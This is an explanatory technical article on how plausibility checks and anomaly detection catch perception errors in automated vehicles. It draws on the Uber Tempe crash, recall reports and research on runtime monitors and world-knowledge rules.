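# Plausibility checks on the perception of automated vehicles, and how they differ from anomaly detection

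## What a vehicle's perception reports and how it goes wrong

An automated vehicle steers and brakes according to a description of its surroundings, which its perception software rebuilds from sensor data several times a second. Sometimes the description includes a car that does not exist or omits a real pedestrian. A plausibility check compares the description with facts that hold independently of the sensors, for example that cars do not float and that pedestrians do not move at 20 metres per second. Anomaly detection, a related technique, looks for departures from a model of what is normal. Engineers use both to catch perception errors while the vehicle is driving.

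*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) divides the driving task into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. Situation interpretation estimates what the surrounding road users will do next, and planning chooses the vehicle's path. An error in perception, the first stage, passes into all the later ones.

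### From sensor data to an object list

In March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The vehicle had been approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h) under computer control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the vehicle's design and recorded data in enough detail to trace the scene through the whole pipeline.

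The car, a converted Volvo SUV, had one lidar on its roof, which measured distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. It covered the full circle to a range of over 100 metres. Eight radars measured distance with radio waves, reaching 180 metres in their narrow scan, and eleven cameras supplied images. Camera images give the most detail about what an object is, as Wörmann and colleagues note, while lidar adds depth. In Tempe, the radar detected the pedestrian 0.4 seconds before the lidar did, and only the radar's first detection included an estimate of her speed.

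A detector, now usually a neural network, turns the sensor data from a single moment (a frame) into detections. A detection is one object reported in one frame, with a class, a box and a confidence. The class is a category such as vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle; Uber's software also had a class "other" for unknown objects. The box is a rectangle in a camera image or a block in three-dimensional space, and it gives the object's position and size. The confidence is a number between 0 and 1. Some detectors predict class probabilities and box coordinates in one pass. Others first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region, which is slower but more accurate.

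A detection's confidence value is a poor guide to the probability that the detection is right. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and fed one network 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the network assigned a digit a probability above 0.95. Engineers still need confidence values because they discard detections below some threshold. Raising the threshold removes more detections of objects that are not there, but also more detections of real ones.

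A single box does not show how an object moves, so a tracker links detections from successive frames into a track, a sequence treated as one object. If a box shifts by 14 centimetres between frames a tenth of a second apart, the object is moving at 1.4 m/s, a walking pace. But a measurement error of 10 centimetres would change that figure by 1 m/s, so trackers smooth their estimates over many frames. They often use a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. In some newer detectors, the neural network estimates speed directly.

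The track also includes a heading, the direction in which the object points. Software predicts that most vehicles will move in that direction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, filed with the US regulator in 2024, describes an exception in which a towed vehicle was at a persistent angle to the vehicle towing it, and the driverless car's software could predict the towed vehicle's motion wrongly.

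Finally, fusion merges data from the different sensors into one object list. Uber's software ranked the sensors and gave priority to more recent observations, while other systems merge camera and lidar data before detecting objects. Each entry in the list gives one object's class, box, heading, speed and confidence. *SoK* (2025), a study of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists the obstacle properties a planner uses: whether the obstacle exists, where it is, what class it has and where it will go. A planner that relies on this list has no independent information about the street.

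### Five kinds of error on the road

Cheng and colleagues list four possible errors in the output for a single frame: a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong class and a wrong size. An object's position can also be wrong, and so can its track across frames.

A false positive is a reported object that is not there, or is not what the software reports it to be. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, found one in recorded driving data that lasted 19 seconds. It sat 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at about 8 m/s. To see what such a ghost costs, they computed the braking it would call for:

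a = (v − u)² / (2 · (R − (v − u) · t))

Here v is the car's speed, u the object's speed, R the distance between them and t the reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stationary object 25 metres ahead requires gentle braking of 1.4 m/s². In the recorded case the required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but over the 19 seconds it added up to 7.2 m/s of lost speed, nearly all the speed the car had.

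Braking for nothing is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers unexpected braking by its driverless cars, in some cases in response to a wrongly perceived risk ahead, and lists eight collisions that may be related. Reports on ordinary vehicles with driver assistance differ on whether crashes followed. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, counts 347 reports of Daimler trucks that may have braked without an obstacle, 24 of them involving a crash. NHTSA closed its inquiry into "phantom braking" by Teslas without identifying any collisions. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes typical slowdowns of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows across them. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. Both NHTSA documents are based largely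 on complaints, and neither establishes how often a ghost object caused the braking.

A false negative is a real object that the software fails to report, so the vehicle may not brake for it at all. Kaul and colleagues found that a detector using both lidar and cameras missed a vehicle directly in the car's lane for about 16 seconds. Avoiding it would have taken only moderate braking, at most 2.4 m/s², because both vehicles were already slowing to a stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions, none causing injuries, in which driverless cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers. It attributes the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the barriers, without specifying which.

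In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of an automated car crossing a junction without traffic lights. In about half of them, they falsified the data passing from perception to control. From a baseline of roughly one collision per hundred runs, missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2 and phantom vehicles by 2.2. Missed detections may not be the worse error in other traffic situations, because all the other vehicles in the simulation were on the crossing street, where none could run into the back of the automated car when it braked for a phantom.

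Reducing false detections tends to increase missed ones, and vice versa. On one public dataset, Kaul and colleagues counted 36,239 false car tracks and 3,252 missed cars for a lidar-only system. A system that also used cameras had 3,440 false tracks but missed 3,865 cars. Both systems used the same confidence threshold, but a given value does not mean the same thing in each. Between 65 and 93 percent of these errors fell below the level at which Kaul and colleagues counted an error as critical.

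A misplaced box is a real object reported in the wrong position. If the error is large enough, an evaluation counts it as both a missed object and a ghost. Kaul and colleagues, for example, matched reported objects to real ones only if they were within 2 metres of each other. In the junction simulations, rotating the reported positions by 5 to 25 degrees multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.5. Stretching or shrinking the reported distances to the junction brought vehicles closer together but had no statistically significant effect on collisions, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

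Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a crash in San Francisco. A driverless car had correctly perceived both halves of an articulated bus pulling out in front of it, but then the rear half hid the front half. The software predicted the bus's motion as if the hidden front were still moving forward and would pull the rear along, when the bus was actually slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the bus. Cruise reasonably classified this as a prediction error, but it began with a wrong position for the front half of the bus.

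The Tempe crash shows a wrong class and a broken track together. These are the main entries in the vehicle's record of the pedestrian, as the NTSB tabulated them:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary and along the neighbouring lane, alternating |
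| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software used an object's class to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and that an "other" would stay where it was. It never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It also discarded the tracking history each time it changed her class, so although she was walking steadily, it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history and therefore no speed.

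The SUV was about 110 metres from her at the first radar contact, but only about 23 metres away when the software finally placed her in its path. From 43 mph, a car braking at the system's design limit of 7 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop. The system also suppressed braking for one second in emergencies, as a precaution against false alarms, and the human operator had been looking down until about a second before impact. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's track when the object's classification changes.

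Tracks also break when an object briefly drops out of view. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulations in which the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds and then reappeared. The controller treated it as newly detected and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. In highway driving, 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision, even though the vehicle ahead was back in the object list before the impact.

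### Finding errors without the right answer

All the error counts above come from comparison with a correct answer, called ground truth. In a simulation, the program stores the position of every object. For recorded drives, people have marked the objects afterwards. A car on the road has no ground truth, so nothing on board can look up whether an object exists. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software monitoring, where a monitor can often measure the state of the system and test it against a requirement. The usual fault diagnosis does not help much either. The Tempe vehicle, for example, reported no sensor or system failure during the entire trip.

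A runtime monitor is a component that checks the perception software during driving and signals suspected errors. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) that traditional safety monitors check a machine's decisions and are often designed on the assumption that its perception is correct. That assumption fails for neural networks, because they can produce wrong outputs with high confidence.

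A monitor also has to be quick. Cheng and colleagues consider a perception system running at 10 frames per second that loses an object, and ask how far the car travels before the monitor detects the loss. At 20 m/s the car travels 2 metres per frame, so if the monitor waits five frames to confirm the loss, the car has gone 10 metres. Monitors can also miss problems. NHTSA has been investigating a function in Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software that should detect when poor visibility degrades the system and warn the driver. The agency lists nine crashes in connection with the function's alleged failure to do so.

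Since a monitor cannot compare the output with the truth, it has to compare it with something else. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues names four indirect routes:

- **Redundancy** compares the output with a second source, such as another sensor. In Tempe the radar had reported a vehicle with a measured speed where the lidar then reported an unknown object without one. A fused system may miss an object only if camera and lidar both miss it, as *SoK* notes, but fog or darkness can impair more than one sensor at a time.
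- **Domain knowledge** compares the output with physics or other established facts. Cars do not travel sideways across a road, so a "vehicle" that did so would be suspect.
- **Consistency over time** compares the output with earlier output. An object that alternates several times between "vehicle" and "other" within about a second, as in Tempe, fails such a comparison whatever it really is.
- **Monitoring the network itself** examines the internal values from which the network computes its answer, and looks for patterns that did not occur during its development.

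The first three work with any kind of perception software, while the last exists only for neural networks. Plausibility checks rely mainly on domain knowledge and consistency over time.

Monitoring the network itself requires some idea of what its training covered. Its training data are labelled examples, such as street images in which people have marked every pedestrian. The distribution of these data describes how often each kind of scene occurs in them. Cars in daylight, for instance, appear very often, and overturned trucks hardly ever.

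## Implausible and anomalous: what the words mean and how they relate

An overturned truck is rare but possible. A truck hovering three metres above the road is at least as rare in training data, and it is impossible. If perception software reports either one, an anomaly detector may flag it as unusual, but a plausibility check should reject only the hovering truck. Published definitions often blur this difference because some define both "plausible" and "normal" by what an observer would expect.

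### What "plausible" means

Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, worked with roadside sensors in Germany that supply automated vehicles with extra data. They describe plausibility as trust in a hypothesis, such as that a reported object exists, based on checking the information against prior knowledge or other sources. They distinguish plausibility from measurement uncertainty, which is the statistical inaccuracy of a sensor reading, and from risk, which depends on how likely an event is and how it would affect someone. If a radar with a precision of ten centimetres reports a car on the roof of a house, the measurement uncertainty is small but the plausibility is low. The risk is also low because the reported car is not in anyone's path.

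In *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, Keser (2023) defines plausibility as the degree to which a neural network's outputs agree with established domain knowledge or expected behaviour. Wörmann and colleagues call methods that check during driving whether a network fulfils given constraints "plausibilization". Some constraints concern meaning: cars are vehicles, arms typically belong to a person, and only traffic lights can give a green signal. Others require that the output stay stable when the input changes slightly, or that several models agree.

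These definitions differ on two points that matter in practice. Geissler and Keser treat plausibility as a matter of degree, whereas a constraint, in its simplest form, is either fulfilled or broken. The definitions also differ on whether the output has to agree with other sources or with knowledge about the world. Agreement with other sources is useful, but it is a different test. If a camera reports a pedestrian and a radar reports an empty road, each report may be possible on its own. We can tell from the conflict that one of them is wrong, but not which one.

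"Expected behaviour" is more ambiguous, since it can mean either what the laws of nature allow or what usually happens. A person running across a motorway is unexpected in the second sense, so a check based on that sense would reject one of the objects the vehicle most needs to detect.

A narrower definition avoids the ambiguity: an output is plausible if it is compatible with the stated world knowledge, within the measurement tolerance. For a measured quantity such as speed, one can write this exactly. Let K be the set of values that the knowledge allows and τ (tau) the tolerance. The set P of plausible outputs is then

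P = { o : there is a value s in K with |o − s| ≤ τ }

The fastest sprinters reach a little over 12 m/s, so K for a pedestrian's speed might run from 0 to 12.5 m/s. With a tolerance of 1.5 m/s, P runs from 0 to 14 m/s. A reported speed of 13 m/s is plausible because the true speed could be 12 m/s, but being plausible doesn't make the reported speed likely or true.

Knowledge often rules out a combination of values even when each value is plausible on its own. For example, 20 m/s is an ordinary speed for a car and "pedestrian" is an ordinary class, but a pedestrian does not move at 20 m/s. *Validation in the ESS* (Morente-Oria, 2026), a page on the European Statistical System, similarly defines validation in official statistics as verifying whether a combination of values belongs to a set of acceptable combinations.

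The combination can even include the raw sensor data. Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, take a neural network's estimate of a vehicle's position, size and heading and calculate the radar echoes that vehicle should produce. If the received echoes do not match, they call the estimate physically implausible. The same heading of 30 degrees can therefore be plausible for one set of echoes and implausible for another. They also point out that estimates can be accurate on the whole and still contradict the physics of a particular measurement, so the check is needed even when the average test score is good.

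"Plausibility" also has a technical meaning that is easy to confuse with the others. In Dempster-Shafer theory, which Geissler and colleagues use to combine evidence, it is an upper bound on how far one can believe a statement.

### What counts as an anomaly

An anomaly departs from a stated model of what is normal. The strictest common version is the out-of-distribution criterion, which Wörmann and colleagues write as

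p_ID(x, y) < ε

Here x is the input, such as a camera image, and y is its correct label. The function p_ID is the probability distribution that the training data represent ("ID" stands for in-distribution), and ε is a small threshold. The probability can be low because the input looks unfamiliar, such as a foggy scene when all the training images show clear weather. This is usually called covariate shift. The probability can also be low because the content is new, such as an animal that no training image contains. This is called semantic shift.

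The label y in this formula is the correct answer, which the survey attributes to an "oracle". The criterion therefore describes the scene in front of the vehicle, not how the perception software interpreted it.

The formula is also less definite than it looks, because nobody knows p_ID exactly and somebody has to choose ε. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this by brightening ordinary test photographs in steps. A network classified 94 percent of the originals correctly, then 80, 55 and 38 percent at successive steps. At 80 percent the network is clearly worse but still usually right, and they see no objective point in the series at which the pictures become out-of-distribution.

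"Corner case" is an even looser term. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), an early attempt at a definition, ties the term to relevant objects that are hard to predict and close to the vehicle's expected path. A child stepping out from between parked cars fits that description, even if the training data contain hundreds of such children. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) uses "corner case" and "anomaly" interchangeably.

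Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to defining corner cases by example. One such definition lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler cars that can take over driving under limited conditions do so only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues instead call an observation a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero. They acknowledge that a corner case therefore stops being one once engineers add similar data to the training set, as when a network trained only on sunny scenes is retrained with images of fog.

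The verdict "implausible", by contrast, changes only when someone revises the knowledge or the tolerance behind it. Adding ten thousand hovering trucks to the training data would make them normal, but they would still be impossible.

### The relation between the two sets

Of all the outputs the perception software could report, P is the set compatible with the knowledge, and N is the set that counts as normal. An output outside P is implausible, and an output outside N is anomalous. People who work with both ideas tend to make two assumptions about them, each of which holds under an exact condition.

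*Every implausible output is anomalous* holds exactly when N lies inside P. If N lies inside P, any output outside P is also outside N, so every implausible output is anomalous. Conversely, if every implausible output is anomalous, no normal output can be implausible, so N lies inside P.

The statement *an anomaly may be plausible* holds exactly when P contains an output outside N, since such an output is by definition a plausible anomaly. If both statements hold, N is a smaller set inside P.

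Suppose the pedestrian speeds in the reference data have a mean of 1.4 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s, and speeds within three standard deviations of the mean, from 0.2 to 2.6 m/s, count as normal. A runner at 7 m/s is 14 standard deviations above the mean, and an object classified as a pedestrian but moving at 20 m/s is 46.5 above it. Both are anomalous, but only the second is implausible, because people can run at 7 m/s and nobody has ever run at 20 m/s.

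| | Normal (in N) | Anomalous (outside N) |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible (in P)** | a pedestrian at 1.4 m/s | a runner at 7 m/s |
| **Implausible (outside P)** | empty by definition, as long as N lies inside P | a "pedestrian" at 20 m/s |

A limit of 31.5 standard deviations would pass the runner, at 14, and reject the other, at 46.5. But that limit is the earlier 14 m/s converted into standard deviations. It comes from knowing how fast sprinters are, and no one would arrive at it from a collection of walking speeds.

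The probabilities themselves are not useful this far from the mean. If the speeds followed a normal distribution, a pedestrian would reach 7 m/s about once in 10^44 observations, yet people sprint across streets every day. The distribution was fitted to people walking, so it doesn't describe people running. Even a person standing still would be anomalous, at 3.5 standard deviations below the mean.

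The closest published counterpart to this relation seems to come from research on language. Wang, Durrett and Erk (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge*, consider things that a man might swallow. Candy is typical and plausible. A paintball is atypical, because texts rarely mention anyone swallowing one, but it is plausible because it is small enough to swallow. A desk is neither typical nor plausible. Their table has a row for each of these cases but none for something typical and implausible, which corresponds to the empty cell above.

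They also measured how much knowledge of physical properties adds to word frequency when judging plausibility. People judged 3,062 short events of this kind, half of them plausible. A neural network that used only how words occur together in texts classified 68 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With added information on properties such as size, weight and rigidity, it reached 76 percent. Of the corrected cases, 60 percent concerned size or weight. Many of the remaining errors involved unlisted properties, such as whether a thing is edible. The percentages do not carry over to vehicles because the experiment concerned sentences, but the pattern probably does, since a record of what has happened is a poor guide to what could happen.

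Large language models still have this problem, although they have seen far more text. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compares sentences about odd but possible events, such as a car getting a parking ticket from a delinquent, with sentences about impossible ones, such as a car getting a parking ticket from a stamp. The models did not reliably assign the possible event the higher probability. When a model ranks the impossible event higher, no probability threshold can accept the possible event and reject the impossible one. Linguists also differ on how plausibility relates to typicality. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) accepts that unusual events can be highly plausible, but treats plausibility as a matter of degree and the most typical events as the most plausible.

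Meteorologists have defined the two sets as ranges of numbers. *BSRN Global Network recommended QC tests, V2.x* (Long and Dutton, 2010) sets out checks for the BSRN, a worldwide network of stations that measure sunlight and heat radiation. The checks give a quantity a wide range of "physically possible" values and, inside it, a narrower range beyond which values are "extremely rare". For sunlight reaching the ground, the physically possible range starts at −4 watts per square metre and the narrower one at −2. Sunlight cannot be negative, but an instrument can read slightly below zero, and the margin below zero works like the tolerance τ. A reading of −3 is anomalous but plausible, while a reading of −10 is implausible.

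The stations' users treat the two cases differently. In *QC Rad qc tests*, NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, assigns a quality flag of 5 or 6 to readings outside the physically possible limits and a flag of 3 to readings below the "extremely rare" minimum. Only the inner range is open to debate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Configuration of climatological limits for surface radiation measurement quality control* that the "extremely rare" test is often too loose to catch subtle faults, and they examine limits based on local climate, which shrink N and leave P unchanged.

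### When an implausible output counts as normal

The lower left cell of the table is empty only if N lies inside P, and several ordinary circumstances break that condition.

Suppose a steel bridge reflects radar waves so that the software in every test vehicle on the route reports, every day, a car hovering at the height of the bridge deck. If engineers build their model of normal from the recorded outputs, the model will include the hovering car. The output is then both implausible and normal, so an anomaly detector will let it pass. A model built from labels that people have checked would avoid this problem, provided that they deleted the false car.

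Adjusting the threshold does not solve the problem. With a probability model, N consists of the outputs whose probability is at least ε, so N lies inside P only if every implausible output has a probability below ε. If one in 500 recorded vehicles is the bridge ghost and one in 2,000 is an ambulance, any ε high enough to exclude the ghost also classifies every ambulance as an anomaly.

It is better to clean the reference data by running the plausibility rules over it and removing whatever violates them. The remaining set is the overlap of N and P, so it lies inside P. Two studies did something similar with other criteria. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that training data often contain misclassified samples, and Guérin and colleagues found that one of their networks still misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on. Guérin and colleagues removed such images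 before fitting a simple monitor, which took almost no effort and helped slightly. Averaged over 54 tests, the monitor then caught 77 percent of the network's errors instead of 75, and the share of justified alarms stayed at about 68 percent.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked a public set of 12,212 training images for software that finds runways during landing. They had specified in writing the positions and angles from which an aircraft should approach, and only 64 percent of the images met these conditions. They removed the rest before training. The removed images showed nothing impossible, so they were not implausible, but they illustrate how far reference data can unintentionally depart from a written specification.

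A wrong rule can also exclude normal cases from P. If a rule caps pedestrian speed at 2 m/s, brisk walkers fall outside P but remain in N, and the error is in P.

The two methods may also evaluate different units. Two cars can each have a normal size, position and speed while their boxes overlap by half. Geissler and colleagues mention that a plausibility check can catch such overlaps. An anomaly detector that scores one object at a time would rate both cars as normal. To compare its result with the check's, one would have to give it a model of normal pairs.

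#### Anomalous input and anomalous output

The most common reason for the inclusion to fail is that the anomaly detector examines the input and the plausibility check examines the output. A camera image is not the kind of thing that can lie inside P, since P contains reported objects. To compare the two, write f for the perception software, which turns an input x into an output f(x). "Every implausible output comes from an anomalous input" then means:

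for every normal input x, the output f(x) lies in P

A plausibility check is useful even on familiar images, because nobody can guarantee that a neural network will never produce an impossible result from one.

Guérin and colleagues tested how well familiarity with the input protects a network against error. They assumed a perfect detector, which rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts all others, and counted the network's errors that it would let through. In 18 of their tests, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the network had never learned, so every answer to them was bound to be wrong. These are the best conditions for such a detector, yet it still missed more than 7 percent of all errors in most of these tests. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were only distorted or had been manipulated to mislead the network.

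The 7 percent figure depends on the share of unfamiliar images in the test, and such images are probably much rarer on the road. Suppose that 1 percent of a vehicle's images are unfamiliar and all lead to errors, and that the software errs on 5 percent of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 images, 100 errors come from unfamiliar images and 495 from familiar ones. The perfect detector catches only the first 100, so it misses 83 percent of the errors.

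Wörmann and colleagues classify plausibility checks under "in-distribution errors", their heading for failures that do not stem from unfamiliar kinds of object. For example, the software can take a familiar image of an empty street and produce a box for a car ten metres tall, a mistake visible only in the box. This classification is slightly too narrow, because an unfamiliar image can also produce an impossible box, which the check will catch too. The check also misses some in-distribution errors, such as when the software takes a van for a small truck, because the result is wrong but plausible.

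An anomaly detector can examine outputs too, for example by learning which box sizes usually occur at which distances. N and P contain the same kind of thing only in this case, which the table assumes. Dario and colleagues propose reserving "out-of-distribution monitoring" for methods that examine only the input. They put methods that examine a network's internal values or its output, including checks on the position and proportions of boxes, in a separate category for errors of the model. They separate the two because when a monitor finds something odd in a network's internal values, nobody can tell whether the scene was unusual or the network misread an ordinary one. Much of the literature nevertheless calls both kinds "out-of-distribution detection".

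Some authors also restrict "anomaly" to events outside the vehicle. Bogdoll and colleagues, for example, limit their survey to natural, external cases and leave out sensor faults. On that reading, an object that the software falsely detects on an ordinary street is not an anomaly, even if such an object is impossible.

### What each verdict suggests

An implausible output points to an error in either the output or the rule. If the knowledge is right, the true value lies in K, and any reported value within the tolerance τ of it belongs to P by definition. An output outside P must then be off by more than τ. If the knowledge is wrong, the error is in the rule.

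Knowing that a detection is implausible is not enough to tell which part of it is wrong. A reported pedestrian moving at 20 m/s may be a ghost, with no real object there. It may also be a real pedestrian whose speed was measured badly, or a motorcyclist whose speed is correct but whose class is wrong. Deleting the object would be right in the first case but could be fatal in the other two. Engert and colleagues take a more cautious approach to implausible headings. Their method rotates the reported vehicle to find which heading would fit the radar echoes better, then corrects the estimate. On 1,192 frames of real radar data, this improved heading accuracy by about 19 percent.

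A plausible anomaly may be a rare real event or an error that happens to look possible, and the odds depend on how often each occurs. Let r be the share of pedestrian tracks that belong to people really running at around 7 m/s, and e the share that show such a speed by mistake. The probability that a reported runner is real is then r / (r + e). If one track in 10,000 is a real runner and one in 1,000 is an error, one reported runner in eleven is real. If a better tracker reduces the errors to one in 100,000 tracks, ten in eleven are real. No pedestrian runs at 20 m/s, so at that speed r and the probability are both zero, however good the tracker is.

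This is why the two verdicts call for different responses. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization makes the same distinction in its recommendations for statistical data. Its "hard edits" identify errors, such as a code that is not on the official list, while its "soft edits" identify suspicious values that deserve a closer look and may turn out to be correct.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, built a comparable division into a test vehicle with two monitors. The first compares the object lists from several neural networks and excludes a network that deviates too far from the rest, so it relies on redundancy where a plausibility check would use world knowledge. The second looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the vehicle switches to a simpler method that fits geometric shapes to the lidar points without a neural network.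 Excluding a single network would make little sense here, because an unfamiliar object may mislead all of them.

An output that passes both tests can still be wrong. The ghost that Kaul and colleagues found, for example, kept its distance ahead of a moving car much as a real vehicle would. Keser points out that a checker that runs only when the software reports something can find false positives, but not objects the software missed.

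The most serious mistake is to treat unusual events as impossible, as the design of Uber's software in effect did with pedestrians away from crosswalks. People cross less often there than at crosswalks, but nothing prevents them. A plausibility check that accepted pedestrians only at crosswalks would have rejected the correct classification.

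## Choosing the knowledge and writing it as rules

Whoever writes a plausibility check has to decide how firmly each piece of world knowledge holds. A rule that accepts pedestrians only at crosswalks, for example, fails because it treats a custom as a fact. Knowledge that holds without exception, or with exceptions that can be listed, can become a hard rule, and an output that violates a hard rule is implausible for that reason alone. Other knowledge belongs in soft rules, which have a weight or a degree of truth. An output that violates a soft rule deserves less trust but is not necessarily implausible.

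### From physics to custom

Wörmann and colleagues list laws of physics, databases of facts and common behaviour side by side as knowledge that can improve machine learning. A plausibility check needs such sources in order of firmness, roughly like this:

| Kind of knowledge | Example of a rule | Exceptions | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry and physics | Two solid bodies do not occupy the same space | None for bodies, though their boxes may overlap | Hard, with a tolerance |
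| Engineering limits | A car does not brake much harder than 1 g | Collisions | Hard, with a margin |
| Maps | Vehicles drive where the map shows a road | Roadworks, an outdated map, an error in the car's own position | Soft |
| Typical properties of a class | A car is less than 2.2 metres tall | Vans registered as cars, loads on the roof | Soft, with a hard outer limit |
| Traffic law and custom | Drivers stop at red lights | Offenders, ambulances, broken lights | Soft at most |

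*WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for artificially generated driving scenes, lists physical rules that its human raters check. Vehicles, pedestrians and buildings must not pass through one another, walking feet must stay on the ground, distant objects must not hide nearer ones, and nothing may appear or disappear without cause. Applying these rules to an object list takes care, because a cyclist who rides out from behind a van appears suddenly in the list although nothing unphysical has happened. The list also represents each object as a box. When an articulated bus turns a corner, a single straight box around it covers road that the bus does not occupy, and a cyclist may be riding there. The tolerance for overlap therefore has to cover the difference between the box and the object's actual shape, as well as the measurement error.

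The rule "a car touches the road" is stricter than physics, which only requires that something hold the car up. A car on the upper deck of a car transporter, for example, travels well above the road. The rule can remain hard if it is rewritten to say that a car rests on the road or on something that can carry it, but the check then depends on whether the software has reported the transporter. If the software reports the cars on the upper deck but misses the transporter, the check will find floating cars. The alarm is justified, but the error is the missing transporter, so deleting the cars would make things worse.

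Physical knowledge can also be written as a calculation. Engert and colleagues compute the radar echoes that a reported vehicle should produce and measure the mismatch as a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of points would have to move, on average, to coincide with the other.

Engineering limits are nearly as firm as physical laws if they describe what a machine can do. The police in Tempe determined that Uber's SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, and the NTSB gives its maximum on an ideal surface as 1 g. A tracker that reports a car ahead slowing at 3 g is probably wrong, but the car may have just hit a barrier. Without an exception for collisions, a check would reject that track when it matters most. Uber limited its software's braking to 7 m/s², but the company chose that limit for its own vehicle, and it doesn't describe what cars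 can do. A check that applied it to other cars would treat ordinary emergency braking as implausible.

Maps help only if the vehicle knows where it is, and they go out of date. *Street-Map Based Validation of Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* describes a check that compares the road areas a network has marked in an image with OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and flags road segments that appear in only one of the two. It also describes a method for correcting the vehicle's GPS position, since an error of a few metres would shift the whole map against the image. At the site of the Tempe crash, a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath in March 2018. The city later replaced it with rocks to make the ground unsuitable for walking, so an older map would still show a path there.

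Engineers can take the typical properties of classes from existing collections. *Integrating Knowledge and Reasoning in Image Understanding* (2019) describes ConceptNet, a large network of everyday statements such as "a reptile is an animal", each with a confidence score. Most such statements have exceptions that nobody could list completely, but the same property can still support two rules, much as meteorologists use two ranges for sunlight. A car 2.5 metres tall is unusual and lowers trust a little, while a car ten metres tall is implausible.

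Traffic law comes last because people break it every day, so a violation is not implausible. Much of the research on traffic law is meant to make the automated vehicle itself behave legally, not to check its perception. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys this work, much of which expresses the law in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. It describes "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance so that a vehicle can break a minor one to keep a major one, for example by crossing a line to avoid an obstacle. A plausibility check has to rank rules by how reliably they hold, so "Stop at red lights" ranks high in a rulebook but low in the table above.

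### What the Tempe software assumed about pedestrians

Uber's software treated the norm that pedestrians cross at crosswalks as a fact, although it had no plausibility check of this kind. According to the NTSB, the software predicted an object's path partly from a goal it assigned to the object, and a pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal. The goal-based prediction therefore did not include crossing the road. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured velocity, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, which it never did in Tempe.

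Arizona law and four signs on the median prohibited crossing there. But the norm was false as a description of what people do, and Uber had the means to know this. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered such encounters, but the company's software did not anticipate them.

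The street's layout made such crossings likely, since the nearest crosswalks were about 116 metres to the north and more than 800 metres to the south. In a one-day count in June 2018, the city recorded 66 pedestrians along about 150 metres of road without sidewalks, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number. Accident records listed no pedestrian injuries or deaths on this stretch in ten years, so someone who based the rule on them could have concluded that nobody crossed there.

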